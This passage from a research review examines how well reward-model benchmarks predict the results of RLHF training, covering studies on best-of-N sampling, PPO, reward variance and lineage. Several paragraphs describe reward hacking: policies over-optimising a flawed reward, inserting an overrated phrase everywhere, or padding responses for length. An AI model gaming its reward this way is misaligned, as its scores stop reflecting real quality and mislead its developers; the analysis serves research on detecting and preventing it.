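Here Q is the average score that the "truth" gives to the policy's responses: at the start, after optimising for the substitute, or after optimising for the "truth" itself. If quality starts at 1.0 and would reach 3.0 with the true reward but reaches only 2.5 with the substitute, the share is 75%. (Removing repeated prompts left Wen and colleagues with 2,733, exactly the number of RewardBench items in Stanford's database, so repeats may explain the 252 items that the database omits.)

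The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for training. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. Many researchers would call correlations of this size moderate or strong, but substitutes with similar accuracy did lead to quite different gains. The 90 combinations reuse ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent cases would.

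For best-of-N sampling, accuracy was a better predictor of gains when the items tested the same skill that the reward model would be used for. Accuracy on mathematics items correlated at 0.61 with gains in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of item. This advantage disappeared in training, where the correlation for mathematics was 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another when a policy trains on all of them together.

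### Training a policy

Frick and colleagues used people's votes as the outcome. They had nine reward models rank 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they built a set of chosen and rejected responses from its rankings and trained a copy of Llama on it with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting chatbots and three others without this training.

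The chatbots' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, a gap at which the higher-scoring chatbot wins about 56% of votes. The original Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. Accuracy on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations was the best predictor of the Arena scores, with a reported correlation of 77%. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. RewardBench had a negative correlation, but Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left a narrow range of scores to predict from.

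With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues compared 12 measures across 12 domains, and this correlation is among the highest they found. The highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high. A more accurate reward model could also produce a worse chatbot. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version on the correctness part of the benchmark (63% against 60%), but the chatbot trained on its rankings scored 31 points lower than the one trained on the smaller model's.

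Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, using 17 different reward models. They measured the policy's average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with training prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
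| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were among the worst for training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, since the reward models and the policy came from different base models. Even a different branch of later training seems to be enough to make a reward model worse for training, as Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same Llama model. In one comparison with the same preference data and main training settings, the policy reached 56.4 with a reward model built on Llama Instruct, and 59.5 and 60.3 with two built on Tulu.

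The published scores show how much the correlations depend on which reward models an analyst includes.

| Correlation of RewardBench 2 with | All 17 reward models | Without the three trained on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N results | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Results after PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |

The positive correlation with training results comes entirely from the three deliberately bad models. Without them, the other benchmarks that Malik and colleagues tested also correlate negatively with the PPO results, from −0.29 for the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations to −0.81 for RewardBench.

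The negative correlations come mostly from the mismatched reward models, so they don't show that a better reward model makes a worse policy. Among the nine matched ones, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points but the trained policies' scores differ by only 1.2, which leaves very little for any benchmark to predict. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. That advice is sensible, although the evidence on lineage comes from one policy and one alternative base model.

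### Why the right order is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a theoretical reason why accuracy can fail to predict training results. Training depends on both the order of a reward model's scores and the reward variance, which is the variance of those scores over the responses the policy generates for a prompt.

Consider a policy that stores one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible response and turns these numbers into probabilities. A step of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, changes each logit by

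step size × (probability of the response) × (its reward − average reward).

If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward, the last factor is close to zero for each and the policy barely moves. Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often, with true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average quality is then 2.5, and the table shows the effect of one step of size 1 with each of three invented reward models.

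| Reward model | Scores, from worst response to best | Accuracy on the six pairs | Reward variance | Average quality after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 100% | 0.11 | 2.59 |
| B | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 100% | 0.0001 | 2.503 |
| C | 0.3, 0, 0.6, 0.9 | 83% | 0.11 | 2.58 |

A and B are both perfectly accurate, but the policy improves about 30 times more slowly with B. C makes a mistake and still does nearly as well as A. Scaling up all of B's scores would help if they were merely small. But if B also gave gibberish a score of −1, most of its range would separate good text from gibberish, which the policy never writes, and putting A and B on a common scale would not remove the difference in speed.

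Razin and colleagues prove a general version for ordinary language models. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

if everything else stays the same. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration, which they do by showing that low variance also keeps the gradient from growing quickly.

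For policies with one logit per response, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that misranks almost every pair, provided that the inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others. The best reward model can also differ among such policies, because the same scores may vary a lot over one policy's likely responses and hardly at all over another's. This could explain the lineage effect, but Malik and colleagues do not report reward variance for their 17 models, so the explanation remains untested there.

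The experiments by Razin and colleagues again used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. They trained five reward models with different proportions of responses from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, and from other language models. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together while preserving their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
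|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed copy of the truth | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The negative correlations are partly due to the squeezed copy, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. According to the paper, other sets of reward models can give a different pattern. The average of accuracy and variance correlated at 0.94 with the rise in true reward, but this result comes from only six reward models and needs to be confirmed on new ones.

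Training with the true reward was at first slower than training with some of the imperfect reward models, but with longer training, gains from an imperfect reward model levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. High variance does not make up for low accuracy. In an experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, and the highest variance for every policy. Training with it increased its own reward the most, but true quality did not increase correspondingly.

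How much variance matters also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt, which would remove most of the difference between A and B. With noisy reward models, dividing by a small standard deviation would also magnify the noise. Razin and colleagues ran some experiments with GRPO, but their proofs cover plain policy gradient with exact gradients.

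### Over-optimisation and the choice of responses

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the simplest version, a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise. Choosing responses with high scores then also favours positive noise, so quality rises less than the score.

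Wen and colleagues worked out how this shortfall relates to accuracy when quality and noise both have normal distributions. If their variances are σ_q² and σ_n², the expected rise in quality for each unit of reward is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_n²) = sin²( 180° × (accuracy − ½) ),

where accuracy is the share of randomly chosen pairs of responses that the reward model ranks correctly. They solved the relationship numerically, but it reduces to this formula. At 60% accuracy, each extra unit of reward brings only about 0.1 units of quality. At 75% it brings 0.5, and at 90% it brings 0.9.

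Under these assumptions, true quality never falls as the reward rises, and a developer can work out the shortfall from accuracy alone. The best-of-N experiments did not match these predictions. With one reward model as the truth, quality hardly fell as the number of responses grew. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the substitutes, including some that were about as accurate as substitutes in the first case. The errors of those substitutes must therefore have been more than independent normal noise.

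A rare error that barely affects a reward model's accuracy can have a large effect on training. Suppose that a reward model greatly overrates any response containing a certain phrase, and that one benchmark response in a thousand contains it. The error can change the result on at most about 0.2% of pairs, but a policy trained on the model's scores can learn to put the phrase in every response. Best-of-N sampling limits the damage because it only selects from the unchanged policy's responses.

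This suggests testing reward models on responses from the policy they will train, but the evidence is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimisation. Wen and colleagues replaced the RewardBench responses with ones from the policy. The rank correlation between accuracy and gains fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, a difference no larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. The results may disagree because Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in the share of reversed labels, which would lower accuracy on every kind of response, whereas Razin and colleagues deliberately varied whose responses the reward models were trained on. Testing on the policy's own responses is probably most useful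 when reward models come from different training data, as public ones usually do. The test still covers only the responses that the policy writes before training changes it.

The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-N sampling, the most predictive items compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good response with a middling one, presumably because training moves the policy towards responses of high true quality. A benchmark for reward models used in training should therefore include many pairs of fairly good responses, although these are harder to label reliably.

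Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two also improved prediction slightly. With accuracy as the score, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When Wen and colleagues held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt still improved prediction for best-of-N sampling but gave no significant benefit for PPO.

A reward model is calibrated if the size of a score difference matches the model's chance of being right. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, calibration error was only weakly correlated with gains from best-of-N sampling (0.17) and PPO (0.06). This gives little support to Gehrmann's suggestion that benchmarks may predict training results poorly because they ignore calibration, though the idea is plausible because training uses score differences.

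### Newer tests of prediction

Several newer studies have repeated the comparison with other policies and benchmarks. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained Tulu 3 8B SFT using GRPO and 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variance in the trained policies' performance. Accuracy on CARE, the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark, explained more than 60%. If the policies were also tested on cultural knowledge, this fits the earlier best-of-N result for mathematics, where items on the same skill were the best predictors of performance.

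*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score did not reliably lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a chatbot test. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics, but the choice of reward model changed coding results by less than 1%.

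Generative judges with similar scores can differ even more in how well they train a policy. *R-Align* (2026) used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three preference benchmarks, to train separate Qwen3-8B policies under the same conditions. Both policies' rewards rose steadily, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *R-Align* concludes that existing benchmarks lack predictive validity for RLHF. A single pair of judges can show that similar scores don't guarantee similar results, but not how often benchmark scores are misleading.

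*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both correlations are low, though those of the two other benchmarks tested were lower, at 0.03 to 0.14. The paper also reports NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking and can be high even when the ranking is poor. *Personalized RewardBench* scored 0.92 and 0.93 on this measure, and the other two benchmarks scored 0.66 to 0.70.

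*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) changes the measure instead of the items. Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, but some do little harm in training and some even help. Reward model C in the earlier example makes a nearly harmless mistake because it puts only the two worst responses in the wrong order. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the paper's harm-aware versions of accuracy usually had higher correlations with the trained policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlations could still be weak.

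### What a better measurement model could repair

These studies use accuracy or a variant of it rather than ability estimated from an item response model. On a complete response matrix, replacing accuracy with Rasch ability would not change the rank correlations, because both put reward models in the same order. Only an item response model that gives items different weights or estimates more than one ability could change them.

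**Noise.** Random error in a score lowers its correlation with everything else. The standard correction is

correlation without score error = observed correlation / √reliability.

The reliability of RewardBench 2 among its 21 leading models was about 0.87, as estimated in the previous section. Removing all the noise would therefore raise a correlation of 0.30 only to 0.32. Noise matters more when a developer is choosing between models ranked close together on a leaderboard, but it can't explain why correlations with training results are so low or negative.

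The two-parameter model gives more weight to items with higher discrimination, but those items may not be the best predictors of an outcome. In Land and Bikel's fit to RewardBench 2, discrimination was lowest for Factuality and highest for Focus. But Malik and colleagues found that Factuality was the best predictor of best-of-N results and Focus was one of the weaker ones. Weighting by discrimination could therefore make RewardBench 2 worse at predicting best-of-N results.

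Choosing weights that predict the outcome would be more direct. The 113 reward models in the best-of-N study are probably enough to estimate weights for six domains, but the 17 in the PPO study are not. Frick and colleagues found a simpler rule. Scoring each reward model by a low quantile of its accuracy across categories, close to its accuracy in its worst category, raised the correlation with Arena scores from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak during training. If so, the usual multidimensional models are a poor fit, because they let a high ability make up for a low one. However, a rise this small across nine reward models is very weak evidence.

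Random mistakes in the answer key don't change the expected order of the reward models, so correcting them should improve prediction only a little. An item response model probably helps prediction most by finding mistakes that follow a pattern, because these can move a reward model up or down the ranking.

No measurement model can recover information that the marks do not contain. Reward models A and B have identical rows in the response matrix, so every item response model would give them the same ability, even though one trains a policy about 30 times faster. A single ability also can't describe a reward model that works well with one policy and fails with another. A developer needs other data to detect these differences. Reward variance is fairly easy to measure, because it requires only several responses per prompt from the developer's own policy and no answer key. Over-optimisation is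 harder to detect in advance, and the best check is probably a short training run with outside tests along the way.

Even with a better measurement model, developers also have to choose which outcome is worth predicting. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for response style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with the correctness measures did not change. Accuracy on human votes therefore partly predicted success at pleasing voters through style. That counts as predictive validity for a developer who wants popular responses, but the adjusted scores are the better outcome for one who wants correct responses.
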